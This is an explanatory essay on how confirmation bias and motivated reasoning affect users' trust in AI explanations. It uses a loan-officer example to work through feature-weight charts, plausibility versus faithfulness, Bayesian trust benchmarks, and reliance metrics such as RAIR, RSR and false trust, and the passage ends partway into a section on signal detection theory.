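# Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning in users' trust in AI explanations

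## Trust, reliance and the biases that can stand behind them

Many AI systems show an explanation next to an output, such as feature weights, highlighted passages or written reasons, which is meant to tell the user where the output came from. Users often trust a system more when its explanation fits what they already believe or want to be true. Psychologists call the biased forms of this tendency confirmation bias and motivated reasoning. But an explanation's fit with a user's existing beliefs can also be a good reason for trust, so researchers have to distinguish justified trust from bias.

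Suppose a loan officer receives an application from a man with heavy card debt who started his job four months ago. Before she opens the bank's AI system, she guesses that he will default. The system also predicts default, and a bar chart shows which facts about the applicant pushed the prediction towards default. The longest bars are for debt and time in the job. She now trusts the system more than she did before.

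The system's recommendation was the same as the officer's first judgement, meaning the answer and confidence she had before she saw any output. This match is called agreement. The chart also showed the facts that she had thought relevant, which is a reason match. Either can occur without the other. The system might have predicted default because of the applicant's age, which would be agreement without a reason match, or it might have predicted that he would repay while the chart gave most weight to his debt and his job, which would be a reason match without agreement.

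When a user's trust rises after she sees a chart explaining an AI's output, she may have reasoned well, or she may have examined the chart less critically because it supported her view. Which of these happened depends partly on what the chart reports and on what exactly she now trusts.

### Kinds of explanation

The officer's chart shows feature weights. A feature is one input to the system, such as debt, and its weight is a number for how far it moved the output. LIME, a common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the system in that neighbourhood. SHAP, another common method, borrows from the theory of cooperative games. As Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, describe it, SHAP treats the features as players and gives each one its marginal contribution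 to the prediction, averaged over all possible subsets of features. The weights add up to

f(x) − E[f(X)],

where f(x) is the prediction for this applicant and E[f(X)] is the average prediction over the data.

Suppose the system uses only debt and time in the job, the average predicted risk of default is 10%, and the prediction for this man is 34%. The prediction would be 24% with only his debt filled in and 16% with only his time in the job. Debt then adds 14 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 16. Time in the job adds 6 or 10 points, so its weight is 8. The two weights add up to the 24 points between 10% and 34%. Wan and colleagues warn that users can misread such numbers. The baseline is an average that may not correspond to any real applicant, and the weight of debt will shrink if the developers add another feature that closely tracks debt,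 even though nothing about the man has changed.

Designers usually mark explanations for text and images on the input. A method scores each word or pixel by its influence on the output, and the display colours those with the highest scores. For instance, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, highlighted the ten top-scoring words or word pieces in a passage that a model had to use to answer a question. On a chest X-ray, the same approach produces a heat map over part of the lung.

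A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, either after the answer as a justification or before it as step-by-step reasoning, called chain-of-thought. Written reasons are the easiest kind of explanation to read, and they most sharply raise the question of whether a convincing explanation is also accurate.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the usual definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. If developers train a separate component to write explanations by imitating human-written ones, its output will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that it describes the model.

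An explanation can be correct about the case and still be unfaithful, a point that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) draws from an earlier definition. Suppose the bank's system relied on the applicant's postcode, while the chart shows his debt. The debt may be an excellent reason to expect a default, but it was not the reason for this output, so the officer will struggle to predict how the system would treat an indebted applicant from a better postcode.

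Plausibility also varies with the user's knowledge and bias, according to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), which defines it a little differently, as fit with the user's understanding of how the model works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reports that researchers often score plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those that human annotators marked. That score is in effect a reason match, with annotators standing in for the user.

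Faithfulness is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers use indirect tests that rest on differing assumptions, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that they have not agreed on a single metric. The officer has no such test on her screen, so any effect the chart had on her trust came from its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

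### What the officer trusts and what she does

When the officer reports more trust, she may mean that she trusts this output, which predicts that the man will default. She may instead mean that she trusts the system in general, across all the applications she will handle this year, or that she trusts the chart as a true account of how the system arrived at this output. She can trust one of these without trusting the others. If she has telephoned the employer and learnt that the man has just lost his job, she can be sure of the output and think the chart worthless. If the chart had shown postcode as the main weight, she might have believed the chart completely and rejected the output for that reason. A questionnaire item such as "I trust the AI" leaves each participant to choose what she is rating, and the experimenter never learns which she chose.

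Each kind of trust also has its own standard. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use autopilots and similar machines, calls trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. The review also considers how far trust attaches to one component or function. The officer's trust in an output should follow the chance that this output is right, and her trust in the system should follow its accuracy over many cases. Her trust in the chart should follow the chart's faithfulness. A reason match is little evidence of that, because the chart could match her view of borrowers without reporting anything true about the system.

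Wan and colleagues add that the format of feature weights can lead users to confuse prediction with causation. If a chart shows that being over 56 raised someone's predicted risk of long-term unemployment, it describes how the algorithm used that feature, but users can easily read it as a claim that being over 56 causes long-term unemployment. The officer, too, may end up trusting a theory about borrowers that the chart doesn't support.

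Trust is an attitude or a stated belief; reliance is behaviour, specifically whether the final decision follows the AI's advice. Lee and See take this distinction from a social psychology model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances permit. Circumstances often interfere, so an officer with forty files left may follow a system she doubts. An officer who is very sure of her own ability may also overrule a system she thinks is good. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe similar mismatches, in which a user trusts a system highly merely because it aligns with her, without assessing its advice, or has to rely on a system she does not trust much.

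Reliance is particularly hard to detect when the user already agrees with the advice. The officer was going to turn the man down anyway, so her decision matches the advice whether or not the advice influenced it. Any measure of reliance has to account for this.

### Confirmation bias and belief bias

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines the bias as looking for or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes or expects, or a hypothesis one is considering. The chart appeared on the officer's screen without her looking for it, so any bias would lie in how she interprets it, including how much weight she gives it and how hard she looks for faults in it. A biased person may still consider contrary evidence, but is less receptive to it and quicker to discredit it or explain it away. Nickerson also treats the process as largely unwitting, unlike a defence attorney's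 deliberate building of a one-sided case, so asking the officer whether she was biased is unlikely to reveal much.

Nickerson describes a related failure that fits her situation. She sees debt at the top of the chart and thinks she would expect this if the man were going to default, but she does not ask what the chart would look like if he were going to repay. If debt has the longest bar for almost every applicant, she learns almost nothing about this man from seeing it at the top.

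Belief bias is a narrower effect, which psychologists study with logical arguments. González and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of syllogisms that they credit to Anderson and Hartzler (2014), and which run roughly as follows:

- All birds are animals. No animals can fly. So no birds can fly.
- All cats are animals. No animals can fly. So no cats can fly.

Both arguments have the same valid form and share the same false premise, but the conclusion about cats is true and the conclusion about birds is false. Someone who calls only the cat argument valid has judged the logic by the conclusion. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) defines this belief bias as endorsing arguments whose conclusions one believes and rejecting those whose conclusions one disbelieves, whatever their validity.

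Evans and colleagues told their participants to assume that everything in the text was true and to say only whether the conclusion necessarily followed. That instruction makes knowledge of birds irrelevant, whereas someone asked whether birds can fly should use what she knows about them. Similarly, the officer's opinion of the man is irrelevant if the bank asks her whether the chart supports the prediction, but it is evidence if the bank asks whether he will default. In that case, agreement between her opinion and the output may properly raise her trust, by an amount that follows from probability theory.

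### Motivated reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes two motives that affect reasoning, the desire for an accurate conclusion and the desire for a particular one. Researchers now mostly use "motivated reasoning" only for cases in which the second desire outweighs the first. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) follows this usage. The desire for a particular conclusion can be modest, as in its example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for her health and would rather go on enjoying it.

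According to Kunda, people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that could support it, and they adopt it only if they can put together a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Suppose the bank pays the officer a bonus for every loan she grants. A prediction that the applicant will repay is then congenial, meaning that it supports a conclusion she wants to be true. An accompanying chart may spare her the search by supplying a respectable justification. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a second effect of motivation, on how much people think. In their account, people accept congenial information quickly and uncritically, but subject uncongenial information to an analysis that lets them dismiss it.

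Motivated reasoning can look the same as confirmation bias from the outside. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the evidence for motivated reasoning, arguing that people might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Kahan, a legal scholar who studies political opinion, distinguishes the two by what determines the weight of new evidence, meaning how much better it fits one claim than its rival. An unbiased person weighs evidence by a standard independent of her opinion. In confirmation bias, her prior belief determines the weight, while in motivated reasoning some goal other than accuracy does. Kahan adds that a goal can shape both the prior belief and the weight of the new evidence, so that the belief appears to determine the weight when the goal actually does. The older literature does not always make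 this distinction. Nickerson, for example, treats the defence of beliefs that people wish to keep as a motivated form of confirmation bias.

People's beliefs and wishes usually agree, which makes confirmation bias and motivated reasoning hard to tell apart. But the officer with the bonus can be convinced that the man will default and still wish that he would repay. Kunda allows for this, since reason often forces people to accept conclusions they dislike. If the system predicts default, confirmation bias would make the officer lenient towards the chart, while motivated reasoning would make her look for flaws in it. If the system predicts repayment, these effects would be reversed.

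### What could lie behind the officer's trust

In the original case, without the bonus, her added trust could have several explanations, and more than one may be true at once. She may have made a justified inference. If her hunches are right more often than not, and the system reached the same answer independently, the output is more likely to be right than she had reason to think before. In that case, her trust should fall back if she learns that the developers trained the system to copy loan officers' past decisions.

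A loan officer might trust a chart explaining an AI's prediction that an applicant will default. If this reflects confirmation bias, she gives the chart more credit than it deserves because it fits her view of the applicant, and she would find equally good evidence flimsy if it supported a prediction that he would repay. If it reflects motivated reasoning, her trust depends on some stake in the answer. For example, she may be tired of risky applications and glad of a reason to refuse one. A change in that stake would then change her trust even if her estimate of the applicant stayed the same.

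Or she may never have read the chart, and may have just seen the word "default", noticed that it matched her own answer, and moved on to the next file. Raees and Papangelis mention complacency and automation bias (a tendency to defer to a machine) among the sources of over-reliance, and both can occur without an explanation on the screen. If so, her trust would have risen just as much if the bank had shuffled the chart's bars at random.

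## How much trust agreement justifies

Probability theory determines how much a user's trust in an AI system should rise when it agrees with her, provided that she can say how sure she was of her view beforehand and what she knew about the system. An experimenter can use this to work out how much an unbiased user in her position would trust the system, and compare that benchmark with the trust that participants report.

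### When the system agrees

Suppose the loan officer is 80% sure that the applicant will default. The bank's system is new to her, and she thinks it equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). Assume that the system is equally accurate for people who default and people who repay, and that its errors are independent of hers.

Suppose 1,000 applications look like this one to her, and 500 go to a good system and 500 to a poor one. If she is right to be 80% sure, 400 of the good system's applicants will default and 100 will repay. The good system predicts default for 360 of the 400 and, by mistake, for 10 of the 100, or 370 in total. The poor system predicts default for half of its applicants, or 250. So 370 of the 620 predictions of default come from the good system, and when the officer sees such a prediction, the chance that her system is good rises from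 50% to 59.7%. Only 130 of the 380 predictions of repayment come from the good system, so if the system disagrees with her, the chance that it is good falls to 34.2%.

Her trust in the system thus differs by 25.5 points depending on whether it agrees with her, even though her calculation is unbiased. She has used her own judgement as an imperfect check on the system's answers, which is reasonable if her judgement is usually right.

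The same count shows how much she should trust the output. Of the 620 predictions of default, 560 are correct, so she should be 90% sure of the output when it agrees with her. Only 140 of the 380 predictions of repayment are correct, so she should be 37% sure of it when it disagrees. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Her confidence in her first judgement | Chance the system is good, if it agrees | Chance the system is good, if it disagrees | Chance the output is right, if it agrees | Chance the output is right, if it disagrees |
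|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% | 78% | 61% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% | 90% | 37% |
| 90% | 62% | 26% | 95% | 21% |

In general, if the user's first judgement is right with probability c and the system is right with probability a, they agree with probability

ca + (1 − c)(1 − a) = ½ + 2(c − ½)(a − ½).

When c = ½, the last term is zero, so a good system and a poor one agree with her equally often. She therefore can't tell from agreement which one she has. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) bases a test for motivated reasoning on this 50% point.

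The officer's trust should also fall further after disagreement (16 points) than it rises after agreement (10 points), because she expected the system to agree. An unbiased user would show this pattern, so a small rise and a large fall do not by themselves show that participants are punishing the system for contradicting them. She expects agreement 62% of the time and disagreement 38% of the time, and weighted by these probabilities the two changes balance, so her trust stays at 50% on average. Participants depart from the benchmark if their trust rises when the system agrees but does not change when it disagrees.

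This all assumes she is unsure how good the system is. If the bank had shown her convincing evidence that it is right exactly 70% of the time, one more agreement should not change her trust in the system, but her trust in the output should still be 90% or 37%. Scores from a questionnaire that doesn't separate the two kinds of trust can't be compared with either number.

It also depends on the system's errors being independent of hers. Suppose developers trained the alternative to the good system on loan officers' past decisions, and it gives the same answer as she does 95% of the time, whether or not she is right. A good system would agree with her only 74% of the time, so agreement lowers the chance that she has the good system from 50% to 44%.

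### When the explanation matches her reasons

An explanation that matches a user's own reasons is further evidence that the output is right only if such matches are more common for right outputs than for wrong ones. Suppose the officer is 80% sure of an output before she opens the chart, and that charts match her reasons for 70% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones. A match multiplies her initial odds of 4 to 1 by 70/60, which gives about 4.7 to 1, or 82%. A mismatch should lower her confidence to 75%, because mismatches occur for 30% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. If matches were equally common for both, she should stay at 80% whether or not the chart matched her reasons.

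Matches might plausibly be more common when the output is right. If the officer knows what leads people to default, and the chart is faithful, she can infer from a match that the system relied on facts that matter. But her theory of borrowers may be wrong, or the chart may show debt at the top for almost everyone. If the method produces plausible reasons for any output, right or wrong, a match is also no evidence that the output is right.

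Wan and colleagues tested reason match with counsellors at a public employment agency, who used an algorithm to assess the risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors were relatively more confident in their final assessment when the feature weights on the screen included factors they already treated as strong causes. Wan and colleagues call this extra confidence unwarranted. By the benchmark, it was unwarranted to the extent that it exceeded what the match rates in right and wrong assessments would support, which the rise in confidence alone doesn't show.

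Those rates are easy to miscalculate because matching reasons and agreement tend to occur together. Suppose charts match the officer's reasons in 80% of the outputs that agree with her and 30% of those that disagree, whether or not the output is right. Once she knows that the system agrees with her, a matching chart is no further evidence that the output is right. But if she is right 80% of the time, right outputs agree with her far more often than wrong ones do, so an experimenter who pools all the outputs will find matches in 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the officer used those pooled rates, a matching chart would raise her confidence in the output from 90% to 94%, when it should have stayed the same. To avoid this error, the experimenter has to compare right and wrong outputs separately among those that agree with her and those that disagree.

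### Overconfident first judgements

So far we have assumed that the officer is right to be 80% sure. If officers who say they are 80% sure are right only 60% of the time, she can follow every step correctly and still make the wrong decision. When the system predicts repayment, she will give that prediction a 37% chance of being right and overrule it. The correct figure is 61%, so she should follow it.

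The error can accumulate if she never learns how the loans turned out. Suppose the system is good. Since she is right only 60% of the time, it will agree with her on about 58 of every 100 applications. She expects 74 agreements from a good system and 50 from a poor one, so after 100 applications she will be over 99% sure the system is poor, unless she begins to doubt her own accuracy.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang study an economic model in which people similarly learn how accurate sources are by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning. They find that small biases in that reasoning can cause large ideological differences in which sources people trust, and can make people overconfident in their reasoning. The resulting disagreements can be about as large when people see diverse sources as when they see only sources on their own side.

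There are therefore two benchmarks for a user's trust. The first uses her stated confidence and shows whether she drew the right conclusion from what she believed. The second uses her observed accuracy, which an experimenter can calculate if the right answers are known, and shows whether her trust was deserved. If an officer is overconfident, her trust may be undeserved even when it follows correctly from her beliefs.

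### Counting the same agreement twice

After the system agrees with her, the officer can correctly conclude that the man is 90% likely to default and that the system is 60% likely to be good. She goes wrong if she then uses the second conclusion to strengthen the first. She might reason that the system is probably good because it agreed with her, so its prediction deserves extra weight. A system that is 60% likely to be good has an expected accuracy of about 74%, up from the 70% she started with. If she applies that higher accuracy to her original 80% estimate, she will conclude that the man is 92% likely to default.

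The correct answer is still 90%, because 560 of the 620 predictions of default are right. That count already includes the possibility that the system is good. She may use her new estimate of the system's accuracy, 74%, for the next applicant, but not for the one whose application led her to raise it.

The error is two points when the system agrees with her but seven when it disagrees. In that case she lowers the system's expected accuracy to 64%, gives its prediction less weight for that reason, and remains 70% sure of default when she should have dropped to 63%.

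In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng call this kind of mistake pre-screening. A pre-screener uses an expert's signals to judge how credible the expert is before forming a view of the question, and then treats that credibility as though it had been fixed from the start. They argue that pre-screening explains why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts to believe.

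*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes a related mistake by a teacher marking exams. When a good student writes an unclear answer, the teacher may reasonably use what she knows of the student to interpret it. But if she gives a good student a higher mark than a weak one for much the same answer, she can't then treat the difference in marks as new evidence that the first is better. The officer would make this mistake if she read an ambiguous chart as evidence of default because she already expected one, and then became more confident because of that reading.

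Double counting also makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose the officer has no opinion about an applicant and consults two new systems, each equally likely to be good or poor. The first predicts default and the second repayment. The predictions should cancel out, leaving her estimate of the chance of default at 50%. But if she double counts, the first prediction raises her estimate to 70%, she then marks down the second system for disagreeing with her, and she ends at 54%. If she had consulted the systems in the other order, she would have ended at 46%. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* discusses the principle the officer violates, that the order in which someone acquires evidence should make no difference to what it is reasonable for them to believe.

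### Is it rational to judge evidence by its conclusion?

Researchers were debating this problem long before anyone studied AI explanations. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) studied advanced graduate students in the sciences and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. Both groups judged research reports to be better when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. Among the students, the size of the effect depended on how strongly they held the belief.

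Even an unbiased reader who is unsure of a report's quality would rate it higher for agreeing with her, by an amount that depends on her confidence, as the table shows. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models a news market in which rational consumers make this inference. They take a report that fits their expectations as a sign of a better source, so firms slant their reports towards what customers already believe in order to gain a reputation for quality. The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the firms, even though each consumer's inference is sound.

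In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argue that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value but criticize disconfirming evidence. They selected 24 students who supported capital punishment and believed it deterred crime, and 24 who held the opposite views, and showed them studies on deterrence along with criticisms of those studies. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more supportive, and opponents more opposed.

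Double counting could produce this result. Suppose two equally unproven systems disagree about whether an applicant will default. An officer who was 80% sure of default should still be 80% sure after seeing both predictions. But if she raises her trust in the system that agrees with her, lowers her trust in the other, and then reweighs their predictions accordingly, she will end up about 87% sure. A colleague who was 80% sure of repayment would become about 87% sure of repayment from the same two outputs. According to Rabin and Schrag, Lord and colleagues make a similar criticism. They accept that people may properly judge a study's value in light of their beliefs, and object only to using those judgements as further support for the same beliefs.

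Polarisation can have other causes, however. Two readers who already disagree about which research methods are sound, for reasons unrelated to capital punishment, might move in opposite directions after reading the same studies. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that polarisation of the kind Lord and colleagues found is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. Such polarisation may also be less common than the fame of Lord and colleagues' experiment suggests. The findings in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* indicate that people who start with a moderate view only infrequently become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

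Rabin and Schrag think a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross is better evidence of bias, because it created different prior beliefs in two groups that started out alike. Students watched a video of a nine-year-old girl in either a well-to-do or a poor neighbourhood, and some then watched a second video in which she answered questions with mixed success. The two groups' estimates of her reading level were 0.39 of a school grade apart without the second video and 0.96 apart with it, even though both groups saw the same answers. An existing difference in how the groups read evidence can't easily explain the wider gap.

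Rabin and Schrag also show how much this kind of misreading can distort a person's beliefs. In their model, a person starts with no opinion and receives a series of signals, but sometimes misreads a signal that conflicts with her current belief as one that supports it. If the signals are 70% accurate and she misreads one in five of the conflicting ones, then after apparently seeing two signals for default she will be 84% sure of it, when she should be 80% sure. Their formulas imply that, at that accuracy, if she misreads more than about 29% of conflicting signals, a false belief will tend to grow stronger as evidence comes in, and she may become almost certain of it. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found support for a similar process in an experiment on financial advice, in which people used unclear signals to reinforce their first impressions of an adviser.

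The two sides are partly describing different judgements. A user's prior belief may properly affect her opinion of the source, since a source that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to be a poor one. It should not affect how much the source's statement counts for or against that same belief. In the officer's case, a prediction of default is 70% likely if the man will default and 30% likely if he won't, whether or not she expected him to default. When she double counts, she lets her own opinion change these figures to 74% and 26%, which is confirmation bias as Kahan defines it. He concedes that such reasoning might be formally consistent with probability theory, which covers how to combine a prior belief with the weight of new evidence but not how to arrive at that weight. He objects that someone who lets her prior belief fully determine the weight will never change her mind,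 and someone who lets it partly determine the weight will reach the truth more slowly.

Scrutiny is a harder case. Kelly points out that people in these experiments seem to pay more attention to evidence against their views than to evidence for them. It is often sensible to examine an argument closely when there is reason to think its conclusion is false, and any flaws that turn up are real. But if the officer searches only unwelcome charts for flaws, she will find more flaws in them even if the welcome charts are just as bad. She can reasonably reject a chart because of a flaw she found, but finding no flaw in a chart she barely examined is only weak evidence that the chart is sound.

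The officer doesn't show bias by keeping her opinion after the system contradicts her, either. An unbiased officer who was 80% sure the man would default should still be 63% sure after the system predicts he will repay, so she would still expect him to default.

Suppose an experiment finds that participants rate a system as 20 points more likely to be good when it agrees with them than when it disagrees. Suppose also that they began as uncertain about the system as the officer was. If they were 80% sure of their first judgements, an unbiased person would have shown a gap of 25.5 points, so they reacted too little. If they were 60% sure, the gap should have been only 8 points, and bias might explain the other 12. An experimenter who never asked how sure they were can't tell these cases apart, so the 20-point gap is not evidence of bias.

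## Scoring trust against whether the AI was right

If the bank gives the loan officer old applications whose outcomes it knows, an experimenter can count how often the system was right when it agreed with her and when it disagreed, then compare her trust with those counts.

Suppose she works through 100 such applications. For each one she records a first judgement, sees the system's output and chart, and makes a final decision. Her first judgements are right 70% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

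| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Officer wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

There are only two answers, default and repayment, so the officer and the system agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They agree in 62 cases and disagree in the other 38.

### Calibration when the system agrees and when it disagrees

The system is right in 56 of the 62 cases (90%) where it agrees with the officer, and in 24 of the 38 (63%) where it disagrees. A calibrated officer would therefore trust outputs that agree with her 27 percentage points more than those that don't, because her own judgement is evidence about whether the output is right.

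Suppose she says on average that agreeing outputs are 95% likely to be right and disagreeing ones 40%. Her gap is 55 points, 28 more than the counts justify. Confirmation bias is one possible explanation, but overconfidence could also account for nearly all of the excess. If she knew that the system was right 80% of the time but believed that she was right 85% of the time, an unbiased calculation would give 96% and 41%. The experimenter can check for overconfidence by comparing her stated confidence in her first judgements with how often they were right.

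Her two errors are closer in size than they look in percentage points. Her trust is 5 points too high when the system agrees with her and 23 points too low when it disagrees, but the correct figure for agreeing outputs is 90%, which leaves little room to err upwards. In odds, she doubles the correct figure for agreeing outputs, from about 9:1 to 19:1, and divides the correct figure for disagreeing outputs by about 2.6.

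Averages can hide both overtrust and undertrust. Over all 100 cases, the officer's mean stated trust is 74% and the AI's accuracy is 80%, so an experimenter who compared only these two numbers would report mild distrust and miss that she trusts 62 of the outputs too much and 38 far too little. Another officer who stated 80% trust in every case would look perfectly calibrated on the same test, even though she would be ignoring her own judgement of each output.

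The 27-point benchmark is also valid only if the officer's and the system's errors are independent. Suppose the developers trained the system on loan officers' decisions, so that it tends to make the officer's mistakes. The officer is still right 70% of the time and the system 80%, but out of 100 cases, both are right in 66, only the system in 14, only the officer in 4, and neither in 16. The system is then right in 80% of the cases where they agree and 78% of those where they disagree, so a calibrated officer would show a gap of only about 3 points. The experimenter should therefore count how often the system was right in each group instead of calculating the benchmark from the two accuracies. This requires enough cases, because a participant who judges 20 applications will disagree with the system about eight times, and a single case will move her benchmark by more than 12 points.

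### Reliance when the system disagrees

Stated trust says what the officer believes about an output, but not whether she acts on it. To score reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measures that compare the user's decisions before and after she sees the advice. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give these names to the four outcomes that count:

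- Correct AI reliance: the user is wrong at first, the system is right, and she switches to its answer.
- Incorrect self-reliance: the user is wrong at first, the system is right, and she keeps her answer.
- Correct self-reliance: the user is right at first, the system is wrong, and she keeps her answer.
- Over-reliance: the user is right at first, the system is wrong, and she switches to its answer.

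Two ratios summarise them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of right advice that the user adopts when she was wrong, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of her own right answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong:

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

In the example, RAIR is calculated over 24 cases and RSR over 14. The table compares three officers who make the same first judgements. One never switches, one switches in 18 of the 24 cases and 4 of the 14, and one always switches. None of them changes her answer when the system agrees with her.

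| Officer | Final decisions that match the advice | Final decisions that are right | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 62% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Switches selectively | 84% | 84% | 75% | 71% |
| Always switches | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

How often an officer accepts advice is a poor guide to how well she uses it. The officer who always switches accepts the most advice but makes more mistakes than the one who switches selectively. Neither ratio is informative alone, because anyone can get a RAIR of 100% by always switching or an RSR of 100% by never switching. Someone who switches at random in a fixed share of disputes has a RAIR equal to that share and an RSR equal to the remainder, so her two ratios add up to 100%. The selective officer's ratios add up to 146%, which shows that she can to some extent tell right advice from wrong.

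Her 84% accuracy supports the same conclusion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing users with a benchmark that makes the best possible use of both their own predictions and the system's recommendations. If the officer had only the two answers to go on, her best strategy would be to follow the system every time, since it was right in 24 of the 38 cases where they disagreed. She would then be right in 80% of all cases. To reach 84%, she must have had some other information about which outputs to doubt. Perhaps she was surer of some first judgements than others, or saw something odd in a chart.

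Real users usually switch much less. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the advice contradicted a person's first judgement, it was right about 62% of the time, close to the rate in the example. But people adopted only 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, so their RAIR was 34% and their RSR 80%, which add up to 114%. They rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them, and accepted it only slightly more often than advice that would have misled them.

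An intervention can also raise one ratio and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than participants who saw only feature-based explanations, and a lower RSR than participants who saw no explanation. The intervals around both differences were wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for RAIR and from 1.0% to 24.6% for RSR. Both differences could appear if examples simply made people more willing to switch to the AI's advice, so the higher RAIR doesn't show that anyone became better at judging that advice.

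### Cases where the system agrees

Both ratios leave out the 62 cases in which the system agrees with the officer, because we can't tell from her decisions there whether she relied on it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements for this reason. Counting the agreeing cases can mislead, since an officer who never switches would accept 62% of the advice even though she would have made all the same decisions without the system.

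A drawback of the restriction is that the ratios leave out the six cases in which the officer and the system make the same mistake. Of the selective officer's 16 wrong final decisions, four come from switching when she shouldn't, six from failing to switch when she should, and six from these shared errors. More than a third of her mistakes therefore have no effect on either ratio. With the system that copies officers' errors, there would be 16 shared errors, and the ratios would cover only 18 of the 100 cases.

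These are also the cases in which confirmation bias could do the most harm. The officer starts with a false belief, the system agrees, and the chart gives reasons for it. If the chart makes her surer of her mistake, her final decision will stay the same and neither ratio will change. A chart can also expose the shared error. If it shows that the system relied almost entirely on the man's postcode, the officer may reconsider and reverse her decision. She will have used the explanation well, but neither ratio will reflect that, because the case falls outside both denominators.

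To learn about the cases where the officer and the system agree, an experimenter has to ask how confident she is before and after she sees the output, or whether she thinks the output is right. When there are three or more possible answers, both ratios also leave out cases where the user and the system give different wrong answers.

### False trust

One measure that does include shared errors is false trust, the share of the answers a user judges to be right that are in fact wrong, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) use in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. If a proportion a of the system's answers are right, and the user accepts a proportion H of the right answers and F of the wrong ones, then

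false trust = (1 − a)F / [aH + (1 − a)F].

If following the advice counts as judging it to be right, the selective officer accepts 84 outputs. Ten of these are wrong, so her false trust is 12%. Six of the ten are shared errors.

But a user can have low false trust and still make poor decisions. The officer who never switches has a false trust of 10%, lower than the selective officer's, although she makes almost twice as many mistakes. She accepts an output only if it matches her own answer, so she rejects right advice along with much of the wrong advice. A user who accepted only the one output she was surest of could have a false trust of zero.

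The formula also makes false trust depend heavily on the system's accuracy. Suppose a user accepts 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If half the system's answers are right, her false trust is 40%. If 80% are right it is 14%, and if 95% are right it is 3%. She judges answers equally well in all three cases, so her score changes only because there are fewer wrong answers to accept. An experimenter who deliberately makes half the answers wrong will get a much higher figure than the same users would produce with a more accurate system. He can use the figure to compare explanations within that experiment, but not to predict how often people will be misled elsewhere.

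### Discrimination and criterion

H and F both depend on how well a user tells right outputs from wrong ones (her discrimination) and how readily she accepts any output (her criterion). Signal detection theory separates the two.

In this model, each output leaves the officer with an impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions vary, but on average right outputs leave a stronger one than wrong outputs. If she plotted the impressions from many outputs, she would get two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point above which she accepts an output, measured from halfway between the curves. The experimenter can calculate both from H and F:

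d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. A negative c means she tends to accept outputs, and a positive c means she tends to reject them.

Suppose that after each chart the experimenter asks the officer whether she accepts the system's output as right, then groups her answers by whether the system agreed with her first judgement.

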